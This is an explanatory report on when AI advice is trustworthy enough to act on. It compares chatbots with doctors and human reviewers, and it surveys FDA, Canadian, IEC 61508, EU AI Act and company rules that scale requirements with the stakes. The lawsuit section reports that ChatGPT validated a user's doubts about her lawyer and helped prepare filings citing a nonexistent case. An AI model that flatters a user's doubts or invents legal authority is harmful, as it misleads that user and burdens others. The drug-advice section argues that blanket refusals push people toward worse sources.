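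But being afraid of a stroke doesn't give her any knowledge of blood thinners, and she could read a chatbot's answer four times without noticing what it had left out. Extra care helps her if it leads her to outside evidence. Participants in the Oxford trial also had difficulty telling good advice from bad, and higher stakes alone probably wouldn't have removed that difficulty.

None of these experiments followed professionals at work. Professionals know more, so extra effort should help them more, as it did for people solving puzzles, but the other research is divided. Haduong and Smith cite a 2023 survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues in which the pressure of responsibility led to worse use of AI advice, though the managers reported their own behaviour. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance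 on automated aids. Expertise doesn't always protect people from bad advice, since wrong output sometimes misled the 46 physicians who assessed skin conditions with a model's help.

### The human reviewer as a safeguard

Some rules require a person to approve an AI system's recommendation before it takes effect. This protects people only if reviewers notice wrong recommendations, and high stakes for the person affected may give the reviewer little reason to check more carefully. In Holstein and colleagues' formula, S is how much the decision matters to the reviewer. An official whose manager counts closed files has much the same reason to sign quickly whether the file concerns a parking permit or someone's only income. Holstein and colleagues are particularly concerned about medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where large caseloads make careful checking burdensome and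 reviewers may not be paid more for doing it.

A reviewer can also introduce mistakes. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers behave like the people in Shaw and Nave's experiment who consulted the chatbot:

| Reviewers | Wrong recommendations caught | Right recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without incentives or feedback | 10 of 50 | 118 of 950 | 158 |
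| With incentives and feedback | 21 of 50 | 74 of 950 | 103 |

In both cases, the review increases the number of wrong decisions. The better reviewers would still be worth having if approving a wrong recommendation did more than about 3.5 times as much harm as overturning a right one. For the other reviewers, it would have to do nearly 12 times as much. These numbers are only an illustration, since officials aren't puzzle solvers, but Johnson cites a meta-analysis that found people and AI together often do worse than one of them alone.

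Real reviewers may be less alert than study participants, because a good system makes few mistakes for them to find. Ten of Haduong and Smith's participants said they came to rely on the AI after it agreed with their first few answers. An official who has approved 200 sound recommendations in a row may not read the next one closely.

An organisation could test whether reviewers are paying attention by slipping in cases with known answers, some with wrong AI recommendations, and recording both the mistakes reviewers miss and the right recommendations they overturn. This would be better than counting how often reviewers disagree with the system because, as Holstein and colleagues' flat bonus showed, people can appear to judge independently if that earns the reward. The organisation could also make reviewers write down their own decision before they see the AI's, as Bo and colleagues did to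 keep participants engaged. That would take nearly as long as deciding without AI, but it may be worth the time when an error would be serious.

Neither measure helps when the reviewer cannot reach an answer without the system, as in Htin's example of the tumour software. In that case, a doctor's signature on the software's result adds almost no evidence that the result is right.

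## Should AI advice meet a higher standard than the human advice it replaces?

Until an AI system meets the standard required of it, its would-be users are left with whatever advice they had before, which may be worse or may be none. Human advisers make mistakes too, and many users can't reach one. These are reasons against demanding that the system make almost no mistakes, even if human reviewers often miss the ones it makes.

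### What a demanding standard costs

Suppose 1,000 people have the same question about their medicines. Doctors answer it wrongly 10% of the time, and only half of the people can reach a doctor. A chatbot answers it wrongly 5% of the time, and everyone can reach it. People follow any advice they get and otherwise carry on as before. Right advice gains a person 1 point, while wrong advice loses them either 4 points or 30.

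| Who gives the advice | Right advice | Wrong advice | No advice | Total if a mistake costs 4 | Total if a mistake costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctors only | 450 | 50 | 500 | 250 | −1,050 |
| Doctors, and the chatbot for people without one | 925 | 75 | 0 | 625 | −1,325 |
| The chatbot for everyone | 950 | 50 | 0 | 750 | −550 |

Suppose 1,000 people need medical advice but only 500 can reach a doctor, and doctors are wrong 10% of the time while a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time. If everyone uses the chatbot, 50 people get wrong advice, the same number as when only doctors give it, but 500 more people get right advice. A regulator who kept the chatbot off the market until its error rate fell to 1% would therefore not reduce the number of people getting wrong advice in the meantime. Reserving the chatbot for people without a doctor would raise that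 number to 75, even though it sounds cautious, because everyone who can reach a doctor would get the less accurate adviser.

The last column shows that a chatbot can be more accurate than doctors and still not be accurate enough to act on. When a mistake loses 30 points, the action threshold is nearly 97%, which neither adviser reaches, so people would do best to ignore both. If a mistake loses only 4 points, the threshold is 80%, and a chatbot that was wrong 15% of the time would help people who had nobody else to ask, even if doctors were more accurate.

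### Better than which doctors, and at what?

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science*, of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system chooses questions for the patient, then tests to order, and revises its diagnosis as results come in. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On 325 cases from emergency department records, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

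This system would fail a rule requiring 95% accuracy but easily pass one requiring it to match those physicians. But UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams normally handle such cases, and the study included neither. The journal cases were also unusually puzzling, so the physicians' 36.1% accuracy is a poor guide to how often a family doctor correctly diagnoses a cough.

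The study tested diagnosis in simulations, so it couldn't show whether real patients would leave out important details, such as a recent clot, or whether the diagnoses would improve their health. Much of the accuracy came from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the journal cases, and Microsoft's system added only about four percentage points, though it cut the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 a case. Patients can already consult something close to the system that beat the generalists, but the Oxford trial suggests that they may get much less out of it. Microsoft plans to test the system with consenting patients at a Boston hospital, alongside their usual care.

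Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess hospital included real emergency patients' cases in their tests of an OpenAI model. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. But doctors had already treated these patients, so the study couldn't show whether the model's advice would have improved their health.

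A trial at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, measured what happened to patients. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and may have nobody senior to consult, often provide primary care in Kenya. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during a visit and flag possible mistakes.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an early study of the tool, examined its use in live care. OpenAI, which took part in the research, reports that the study covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool. iAfrica adds that treatment errors fell by 13%, and that two patients died whose deaths might have been preventable if clinicians had followed the tool's alerts. Ignoring good AI advice can therefore harm people too.

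The later trial was less encouraging. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer didn't. But the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which supplied 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more.

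Experts who read the officers' notes did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. These improvements may have been too small to affect many patients within two weeks, since few treatments failed in either group. A large benefit to one person can also have little effect on an average. An officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a baby with a heart defect.

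The trial provides little reassurance about rare harms. Only 33 patients died or went into hospital, and detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Reviewers found no sign that the tool had caused any of these events, but Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating this as proof that care was equally safe with and without the tool.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated about 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed only a fifth of them fully and ignored nearly a quarter. The panel thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72% of cases. The freedom to reject the tool's advice let officers protect patients from the roughly 4% of alerts that were unsafe or inappropriate, but it probably also wasted much of the tool's benefit.

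The tool cost about four cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. Because the tool costs so little and an officer still makes every decision, a clinic could reasonably use it without proof that patients recover more often. The same evidence wouldn't justify replacing the officers, because the trial never tested the tool without them.

### Reasons to ask more of AI

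People who want a higher standard for AI think comparing its average performance with that of humans leaves out too much. One fault in a chatbot can mislead everyone who asks the same question. That is a reason to test the chatbot more thoroughly, but it doesn't mean it must make fewer mistakes than doctors before anyone uses it.

The average can also hide harm to particular groups. Suppose the chatbot in the example is wrong 3% of the time for nine in ten patients and 23% of the time for the rest, who have rare conditions. Its overall error rate is still 5%, but patients with rare conditions would be much better off with a doctor who is wrong 10% of the time. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, objects to accepting this kind of harm for the sake of a better average, and this is a strong objection to comparing only overall scores. The remedy is to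 compare the chatbot with doctors separately for each group and send patients to whichever is better for them.

AI systems also make mistakes that people don't expect. Berz cites research in which models used in hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. He attributes such failures partly to difficulty with unusual cases, including patients with abnormal vital signs. Those signs would normally alarm a doctor, so someone relying on the model might not think to check whether it had accounted for them. But Berz also describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI did better than either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes.

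Another worry is that chatbot users have fewer ways to complain or sue than doctors' patients do. This is a good reason to hold companies accountable for their products, but a weak reason to withhold a more accurate adviser, because most patients care more about avoiding a stroke than about being able to hold someone responsible for it.

Finally, doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern and cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. Suppose AI cuts doctors' error rate from 10% to 5%, but their rate without it gradually rises to 15%. Patients are then better off on average only if AI is available for more than half of them. A hospital would therefore need to keep measuring how well its doctors work without the system, because testing only the system would miss a decline in their skills.

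### Is a doctor obliged to follow the better adviser?

Berz argues that English doctors have no duty to use an AI system, or to follow its advice, merely because it is more accurate than the average doctor. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Under *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis, so doctors can't defend an outdated practice just by showing that their colleagues share it.

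Her argument rests on two things the doctor may not know: how often the system will be wrong about patients like his, and whether it is more accurate than he is. The developers may have tested the system on very different patients. And although a system that is wrong 5% of the time beats an average doctor who is wrong 10% of the time, a doctor who is wrong only 3% of the time would do worse by relying on it. Berz made the same point in Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory*, where she contrasted AI with drugs, whose risks a doctor can assess without comparing the drug with his own judgement.

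The comparison with the individual doctor is weaker than it looks because few doctors know their own error rates, and a doctor who doesn't know his has little reason to assume he is better than average. His uncertainty about the system's test results is a better reason for caution, but testing the system on patients like his can reduce it.

Berz accepts that a duty to use AI could develop. Regulators would first have to approve the system, and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the English health service, would have to endorse it. Doctors would also need enough information about its data and limits to judge when to use it. A doctor who then declined to use it would have to give a reason that amounted to more than unease, such as that the patient had refused or that her case was outside the system's intended use. Before he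 had a duty to follow a particular recommendation, he would also have to be able to understand, in medical terms, why the system made it.

This last condition may be too strict. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show that patients benefit. Berz replies that approval of an AI system doesn't yet offer the assurance that approval of a drug does. That is a good objection to today's approvals, but strong trials could provide that assurance even if the system remained hard to explain. Explanations can also mislead, as Berz acknowledges.

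Others expect the law to be more demanding of doctors. Berz quotes Froomkin and colleagues, who predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would require doctors to use machines for some kinds of diagnosis once the machines were demonstrably better. Her own argument is about systems that analyse medical data, and she excludes generative AI, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy. It is also about what a court can blame a doctor for. A doctor may have no legal duty to follow a more accurate system and still be making a mistake by ignoring it, and a patient harmed by that mistake might have no claim against him.

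### People who will not ask a doctor

Advice on illegal drugs is a hard case because the best human adviser may be available but the user won't ask them. Etkin and Joralemon, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, describe people who ask chatbots about mixing drugs or managing withdrawal because they feel too stigmatised to ask a clinician. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 study which found that chatbots could answer questions about substance use well but occasionally gave dangerous misinformation. Poison control centres and emergency departments have reported patients who acted on chatbots' advice about drug interactions.

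Etkin and Joralemon argue that refusing to answer such questions drives people to less reliable sources. They would hold chatbots to roughly the same rule as US doctors, who cannot prescribe drugs such as heroin but can counsel patients who take them, and may be required to warn them about dangerous combinations. Under this rule, a chatbot could explain how to test a drug for fentanyl, an opioid lethal in tiny amounts, but not how to make methamphetamine. It should also refer users to specialists and services that help people use drugs more safely.

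Even when the alternative is no adviser at all, not every chatbot answer is acceptable. Suppose someone asks whether two drugs are safe to take together. If the chatbot wrongly warns her against it, she may lose an evening's enjoyment, but if it wrongly reassures her, she may die. She should therefore act on a warning from a fairly unreliable chatbot, but not on reassurance from one. The reassurance is dangerous mainly if she was hesitating, because it may change nothing if she would have taken both drugs anyway.

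Safety advice could encourage drug use, but the increase would have to be large to outweigh a real improvement in safety. If advice halves the risk each time someone takes a drug, total harm rises only if people take it more than twice as often.

Medically sound advice can also have different legal consequences for different users. Oregon and Colorado license people to supervise the therapeutic use of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, but it remains illegal under federal law. The same advice could help one user take part in a state-approved programme and help another commit a crime. Etkin and Joralemon note that current models generally can't adjust their advice to the user's location. They oppose tracking individual users, because fear of surveillance could stop people from asking at all. Instead, they want developers to look for patterns of risk across many conversations.

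The decline in medical disclaimers since 2022 matters less here than it might seem. "Ask your doctor" is little help to someone who is using a chatbot to avoid doing so, and a warning on every answer doesn't help her tell reliable answers from doubtful ones. But removing warnings as models improve is also risky, because an answer about an unusual drug combination may then look as trustworthy as an answer about a common one. A specific warning, such as "nobody has studied this combination", would help her more than a general disclaimer.

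### Choosing the comparison

AI advice should be compared with what the person would do without the AI. If she can reach an expert in time and at a reasonable cost, it should be compared with the expert's advice. A patient who can ring the doctor who prescribed her blood thinner shouldn't stop taking it on a chatbot's advice just because the chatbot is better than guessing. For puzzling cases like those in Microsoft's study, a hospital with specialists should compare the system with its specialists, even if the system easily beats a generalist.

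If an AI would replace a particular adviser, it should advise the same people at least as well, including those with unusual needs. A health insurer that wants to replace its nurses' telephone line with a chatbot should compare the chatbot with the nurses. The insurer can't justify a worse chatbot by saying that callers would otherwise have nobody to ask, because they could still ask the nurses if it kept the line open.

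If a person has nobody else to ask, AI advice is good enough if following it leaves her better off than acting on her own judgement. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, so her own judgement will often be the fair comparison there. But a government that stopped training clinicians because chatbots were better than nothing would make the shortage permanent. It should compare the chatbots with the clinicians it could have trained.

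A chatbot's developer can't know in advance whether a user could get advice from a person instead, but the chatbot can ask who she can reach. Someone who feels unwell after taking a new medicine should go to a pharmacist if there is one nearby. If she is on an overnight ferry with no medical staff, she needs the chatbot's best answer now, even if a pharmacist's would be more reliable.

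## How do existing rules scale their requirements with the stakes?

A ferry passenger has to decide alone how far to trust a chatbot, but drug companies, government departments and chemical plants usually have rules to follow. Some of these rules already require more when a mistake would do more harm. Depending on the rule, this can mean a more accurate system, better evidence that it is accurate, or only approval from someone more senior.

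### A drug trial that sends people home

Companies increasingly use AI to produce the evidence they send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when seeking approval for medicines. The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for showing that an AI model is good enough for this use. In one hypothetical example, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, everyone who took the drug stayed in hospital for 24 hours. The company now wants to use an AI model to predict from lab values and other measurements who can safely go home.

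In step 1, the company states the question of who can do without the night in hospital. In step 2, it defines the context of use, meaning what the model will do and whether any other evidence will inform the decision. For Drug A, the decision will depend on the model alone. In step 3, the company rates the model's risk by combining its influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. Drug A's model has high influence because it is the only evidence used. The consequence is also high, since someone sent home by mistake could have the reaction far from proper treatment, so the model's risk is high.

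FDA compares this with a factory where an AI system uses pictures of vials to check that each holds the right amount of an injectable drug. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high here too. But staff also measure a sample from every batch, so the AI system has little influence and its risk is only medium.

FDA's examples stop there, but Drug A would go through the other steps in much the same way. In step 4, the company plans how to show that the model is credible. Because the risk is high, FDA may ask for full details of how the model works, what data the company trained it on, and how well it performs on data it wasn't trained on. The model should also meet stricter performance targets than a low-risk model, for which FDA might ask for very little information. The company carries out the plan in step 5 and reports the results in step 6, including any departures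 from the plan.

In step 7, the company and the FDA judge whether the evidence is good enough for this use. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously or give it more data, add safeguards, try a different kind of model, or revise or abandon the planned use.

Adding other evidence would probably work best for Drug A. If the harm of wrongly sending someone home is 9,999 times the benefit of rightly doing so, the action threshold is 0.9999. Supporting that by testing alone would take about 30,000 people without an error, far more than most drug trials enrol. If the company instead kept everyone for six hours and repeated their blood tests, the trial could be just as safe with a much less accurate model.

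This scheme raises the standards for competence and evidence together, which makes sense for an adviser. But it contains no numbers, so the company and FDA must agree case by case on how much accuracy is enough. Its measure of the stakes is also incomplete, because the risk rating includes the harm from a wrong decision but not the benefit of a right one, such as fewer nights in hospital.

The guidance isn't binding and still seems to be a draft. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* described it as a draft at the end of June 2026, and no final version appears to have come out since. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reported in July that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. A final version may have a different title, because under an executive order US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead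 of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software in decisions about people's benefits, permits and other legal interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision with the system's help. It therefore covers AI advice to officials.

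A department scores its own system using the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Data accounts for 55 of the points, impact for 52, the project for 22, the system for 17, the algorithm for 15 and the type of decision for 8. A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts the system at level I, up to 50% at level II, up to 75% at level III, and anything higher at level IV. Another 41 questions cover precautions, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of the points on these questions can take 15% off its risk score.

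Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making changed in June 2025. The table shows what each level would require under the proposals that preceded the change, set out in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The peer review column also draws on the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which follows the newer text.

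| Level | Peer review | Human involvement | Explanation | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | System can decide alone; staff check its quality and can override it | Published general account of how the system works | Senior official in charge of the programme |
| II | At least one expert | As level I | Also an individual explanation to anyone refused a benefit or service, or facing regulatory action | As level I |
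| III | At least one expert | Staff review the system's output, and a person makes the final decision | As level II | The department's most senior official |
| IV | At least two experts and two independent reports | As level III | As level II | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no approval at all for levels I and II.

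Departments must test every system. Systems at higher levels get more scrutiny and need sign-off from someone more senior, but the table doesn't require a system to be more accurate at level IV than at level I. The biggest change comes at level III, where a person has to make the final decision. That helps only if the person notices the system's errors, which people often fail to do.

Precautions can also remove this safeguard. A system that scores 90 points, or 53% of the maximum, is at level III. If the department has taken enough precautions, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system can make decisions alone. Good audit trails and privacy safeguards are useful, but they don't make the system's decisions correct.

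The scoring also gives the stakes little weight. A system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision, but no other points, would have 60 points, or 36% of the total, and be at level II. A system with no points for either, but the maximum for everything else, would have 64% and be at level III. Real scores won't be this lopsided, because serious decisions usually involve sensitive personal data, but a grave decision made with simple data could still be assigned too low a level.

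Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about precautions, but for questions about risk it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it, which is the opposite of what an evidence standard should do. Peer reviewers start by checking the department's answers, but a system that its department has rated at level I gets no peer review. The department must still publish its assessment, so outsiders can at least object.

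### Levels with failure rates attached

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and software systems that prevent accidents, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Unlike the FDA and Canadian schemes, it assigns a failure rate to each of its safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if it works continuously |
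|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers find the level by comparing how often an accident would happen without the software with how often they will accept it. Suppose the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every ten years and, without the software, would burst the tank and kill someone. If the engineers will accept one such death in 20,000 years, the software may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which requires level 3. Suppose they then add a mechanical relief valve that works 99 times in 100, independently of the software. The software is now needed only once in 1,000 years, so it may fail one time in 20, and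 level 1 is enough.

The accident would be just as deadly, but the software needs to be only a hundredth as reliable because something else usually prevents the accident. FDA's factory example follows the same reasoning without the arithmetic. Even with the arithmetic, somebody still has to make the value judgement that one death in 20,000 years is acceptable.

By this measure, a chatbot that gives wrong advice one time in 20 would reach only level 1. Testing alone can seldom prove that complicated software meets the failure rates required at the upper levels, so engineers also have to follow stricter methods as the level rises. At level 4, the standard highly recommends formal mathematical methods for specifying what the software must do. The assessor must be more independent too. A colleague who didn't work on the system can assess it at level 1, but a separate organisation must do so at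 level 4. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 or above.

Strict methods are only indirect evidence of a low failure rate, since a team can follow all of them and still misunderstand what the software needs to do. But numerical limits on the failure rate are more useful than words like "high" and "moderate" because everyone can see when a system has fallen short. These limits work because engineers can say exactly what the system is for and what counts as a failure. Both would be much harder to define for advice about giving up a career.

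### One high-risk class in Europe

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by their purpose. It bans a few uses and imposes detailed requirements on others, which it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or because its provider, usually the developer, intends it for a listed purpose, such as choosing whom to hire, admit to a university or lend to.

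The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. These requirements apply to all high-risk systems, so the Act raises its requirements in one large step, while Canada's rules have four levels. How much the Act's requirements vary with the stakes within the high-risk class depends mostly on how providers and regulators interpret "appropriate".

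Providers decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk, and for most of the listed purposes they also assess their own compliance. They can exempt a system with a listed purpose if it doesn't profile people and doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only sorts documents before a person reads them. The exemption resembles FDA's rating of influence, except that influence is classed only as material or not.

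None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to begin for the listed purposes on 2 August 2026, but a regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. National Law Review gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

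### The chatbot at home

If the carer's employer uses an AI system to decide whom to promote, that system will count as high-risk under the Act from December 2027, but the chatbot she asks about leaving her job will not. This holds even if both run on the same model, because the chatbot's developer didn't design it for promotions or any other listed purpose. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal reasons from the duties it places on organisations that use it. The exemption is sensible, because she shouldn't have to keep compliance records, but it means no organisation oversees how she uses the chatbot's answers.

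The other schemes don't cover her either. Canada's directive covers government decisions, the FDA's guidance covers evidence about drugs, and IEC 61508 covers systems with a defined safety function. In each case, the stated purpose makes it possible to estimate how much harm a mistake would do. A general chatbot has thousands of purposes, which its users choose.

FDA rules may eventually cover some of this. In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes a framework that would rate a device on how much it does independently, from giving general information to taking clinical action, and on the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Since nobody can test every question a patient might ask, FDA suggests evaluating these devices somewhat like hospitals evaluate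 clinicians, first with tests of knowledge, safety and communication, and then in real or realistic clinical conditions. The clinical stage is essential because the Oxford trial found that a model can identify the right diagnosis and still fail to help the person using it.

FDA also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that devices for patients may need stricter controls than devices for clinicians, because people with less expertise are worse at spotting errors. This distinction, which the Canadian levels and the EU's high-risk class lack, is a good idea because it would make the requirements depend on how well users can check the output as well as on the stakes.

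But these are questions for discussion. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* points out that FDA's paper is not even draft guidance, and that it doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority for what it suggests. US law also defines a medical device partly by its intended use, so a chatbot whose developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment may fall outside the definition, even if millions of people use it for those purposes.

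### Company policies, state laws and lawsuits

Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in 2025, treats certain subjects as high-risk, including law, healthcare, insurance and finance. An organisation that uses Claude to advise the public on these subjects must have a qualified professional review the advice first and must disclose that it used AI. Advice on sleep, stress or exercise is exempt. The policy has only two levels of requirements, which depend on the subject rather than the size of the possible loss, so medical guidance about hay fever would face the same requirements as guidance about blood thinners. It also does little for someone who uses the chatbot directly, because no organisation reviews the answer before she sees it.

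OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its products for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Read literally, that covers a patient who asks ChatGPT whether she should stop her blood thinner. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, said ChatGPT's behaviour hadn't changed, after some people took the rule to mean that it would no longer discuss health or law. The rule therefore puts responsibility on the patient without giving her better evidence or a different answer. Neither company's rule requires the developer to show that the advice is any good.

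Some US states regulate AI therapy, in quite different ways. Illinois banned it in August 2025. Licensed therapists there can use AI for administrative and supporting work, but it may not conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. No amount of evidence would make AI therapy legal under this law, even a trial showing that a chatbot treated depression as well as a good therapist does.

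Utah's law, also from 2025, encourages companies to test mental health chatbots. Companies must tell users that the chatbot isn't human, and they can gain some legal protection by adopting and following a written safety policy. Among other things, the policy must involve licensed therapists in developing the chatbot and provide for tests, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would. This is a real standard of competence, but its weakness is that the company designs the tests and has an interest in passing them.

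Illinois's approach is easier to enforce, and it protects people from products that nobody has tested properly. Utah's is better for people who can't find or afford a therapist, if the tests are done honestly. Both laws apply most clearly to products marketed as therapy, and are harder to apply to a general chatbot when a user who asked for a recipe goes on to describe her panic attacks.

Companies can be sued over advice from their general-purpose chatbots. In March 2026, the US arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois. According to its complaint, a woman who had settled a disability claim with the insurer came to doubt her lawyer's advice and asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT's answer supported her doubts, and she dismissed the lawyer, tried to reopen the case, and used ChatGPT to prepare dozens of court filings, one of which cited a case that didn't exist.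 The insurer sought $300,000 for the cost of responding and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* is unusual because the company suing said that someone else's reliance on the advice had cost it money. A developer that considered only harm to its users would have missed this cost.

The insurer also accused OpenAI of practising law without a licence. On that claim, accurate advice would be as unlawful as advice citing invented cases, so OpenAI couldn't defend itself by proving that ChatGPT is usually right. A product liability claim, like the one a court allowed to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, gives a developer more reason to gather evidence, because the product's safety is in dispute. In either case, a court rules on one set of facts after the harm, so it can't set a scale of requirements in advance.

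### Does any scheme count self-determination?

Canada's scheme takes autonomy into account to a small extent. Its questionnaire covers effects on "rights and freedoms, equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy", and the 2024 proposals put autonomy into the definitions of all four levels. But autonomy is one of many considerations in an area worth less than a third of the points, and it concerns how a government decision affects someone. When a high score brings in a human official, that official gains control of the decision, while the person affected does not. The explanation that person receives helps them more, because it gives them something to challenge.

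*Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) will require public bodies and some private companies in Europe to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it. These assessments could cover self-determination, but early signs are not encouraging. FRA (2025), the EU's agency for fundamental rights, found that providers were generally aware of risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but that many did not consider other risks. For example, providers of systems that assess children's reading often failed to consider the right to education.

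The AI Act also bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. If a chatbot gradually changed the carer's values but left her just as well off, the ban would probably not apply.

The FDA's draft guidance and IEC 61508 are about safety and product quality, so they don't address the question. The company policies and state laws mostly depend on whether the advice belongs to a licensed profession. Nobody needs a licence to tell a woman to give up her career or leave her husband, so a chatbot can face stricter rules when it explains her lease than when it gives her that kind of advice.

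## What would graded requirements on AI advice look like?

The schemes in force don't cover people who ask a general chatbot for advice at home. Researchers have proposed graded schemes for other uses of AI, and some of their ideas would also work for these people.

### An evidence ladder

Bouzoukas (2025), in *The Evidence Ladder*, sets out five levels of evidence for AI systems that score, sort or advise people.

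| Level | Evidence | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers' own tests on selected or past data; success stories | Whether the system works for real people in varied conditions |
| 2 | Simulations and tests on data held back from development | Long-term behaviour, how users adapt, side effects |
| 3 | Independent audit or peer review | How the system behaves inside real institutions |
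| 4 | Limited use with monitoring and a real option to withdraw it | Whether the results hold in other places, times and communities |
| 5 | Assessment by a regulator or standards body, then continuous monitoring | – |

The required level rises with the stakes and with how hard a decision is to reverse. Product recommendations need only level 1 or 2. Software that shortlists job applicants needs an independent audit and then a monitored pilot, which in Bouzoukas's example runs for six months in two parts of a company. If the share of applicants selected from any group stays below an agreed minimum for two weeks in a row, the company pauses the tool. Software that decides who gets welfare payments needs a pilot and then certification. At every level, Bouzoukas also asks which people the evidence came from, since a tool that worked in a large, well-funded hospital may do worse in an understaffed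 clinic.

The levels specify the kind of evidence but not how much is needed or how accurate the system must be. A pilot with 40 people ranks above a test on 40,000 held-back cases, although the larger test would reveal far more about rare errors. *The Evidence Ladder* is also mainly about systems that judge people, and its lowest category includes "recommendations that users can ignore". Users can ignore anything a chatbot recommends, so advice to stop taking a blood thinner could fall into the same category as a film recommendation. The ladder also doesn't require checking individual answers or protecting users' control over their own lives.

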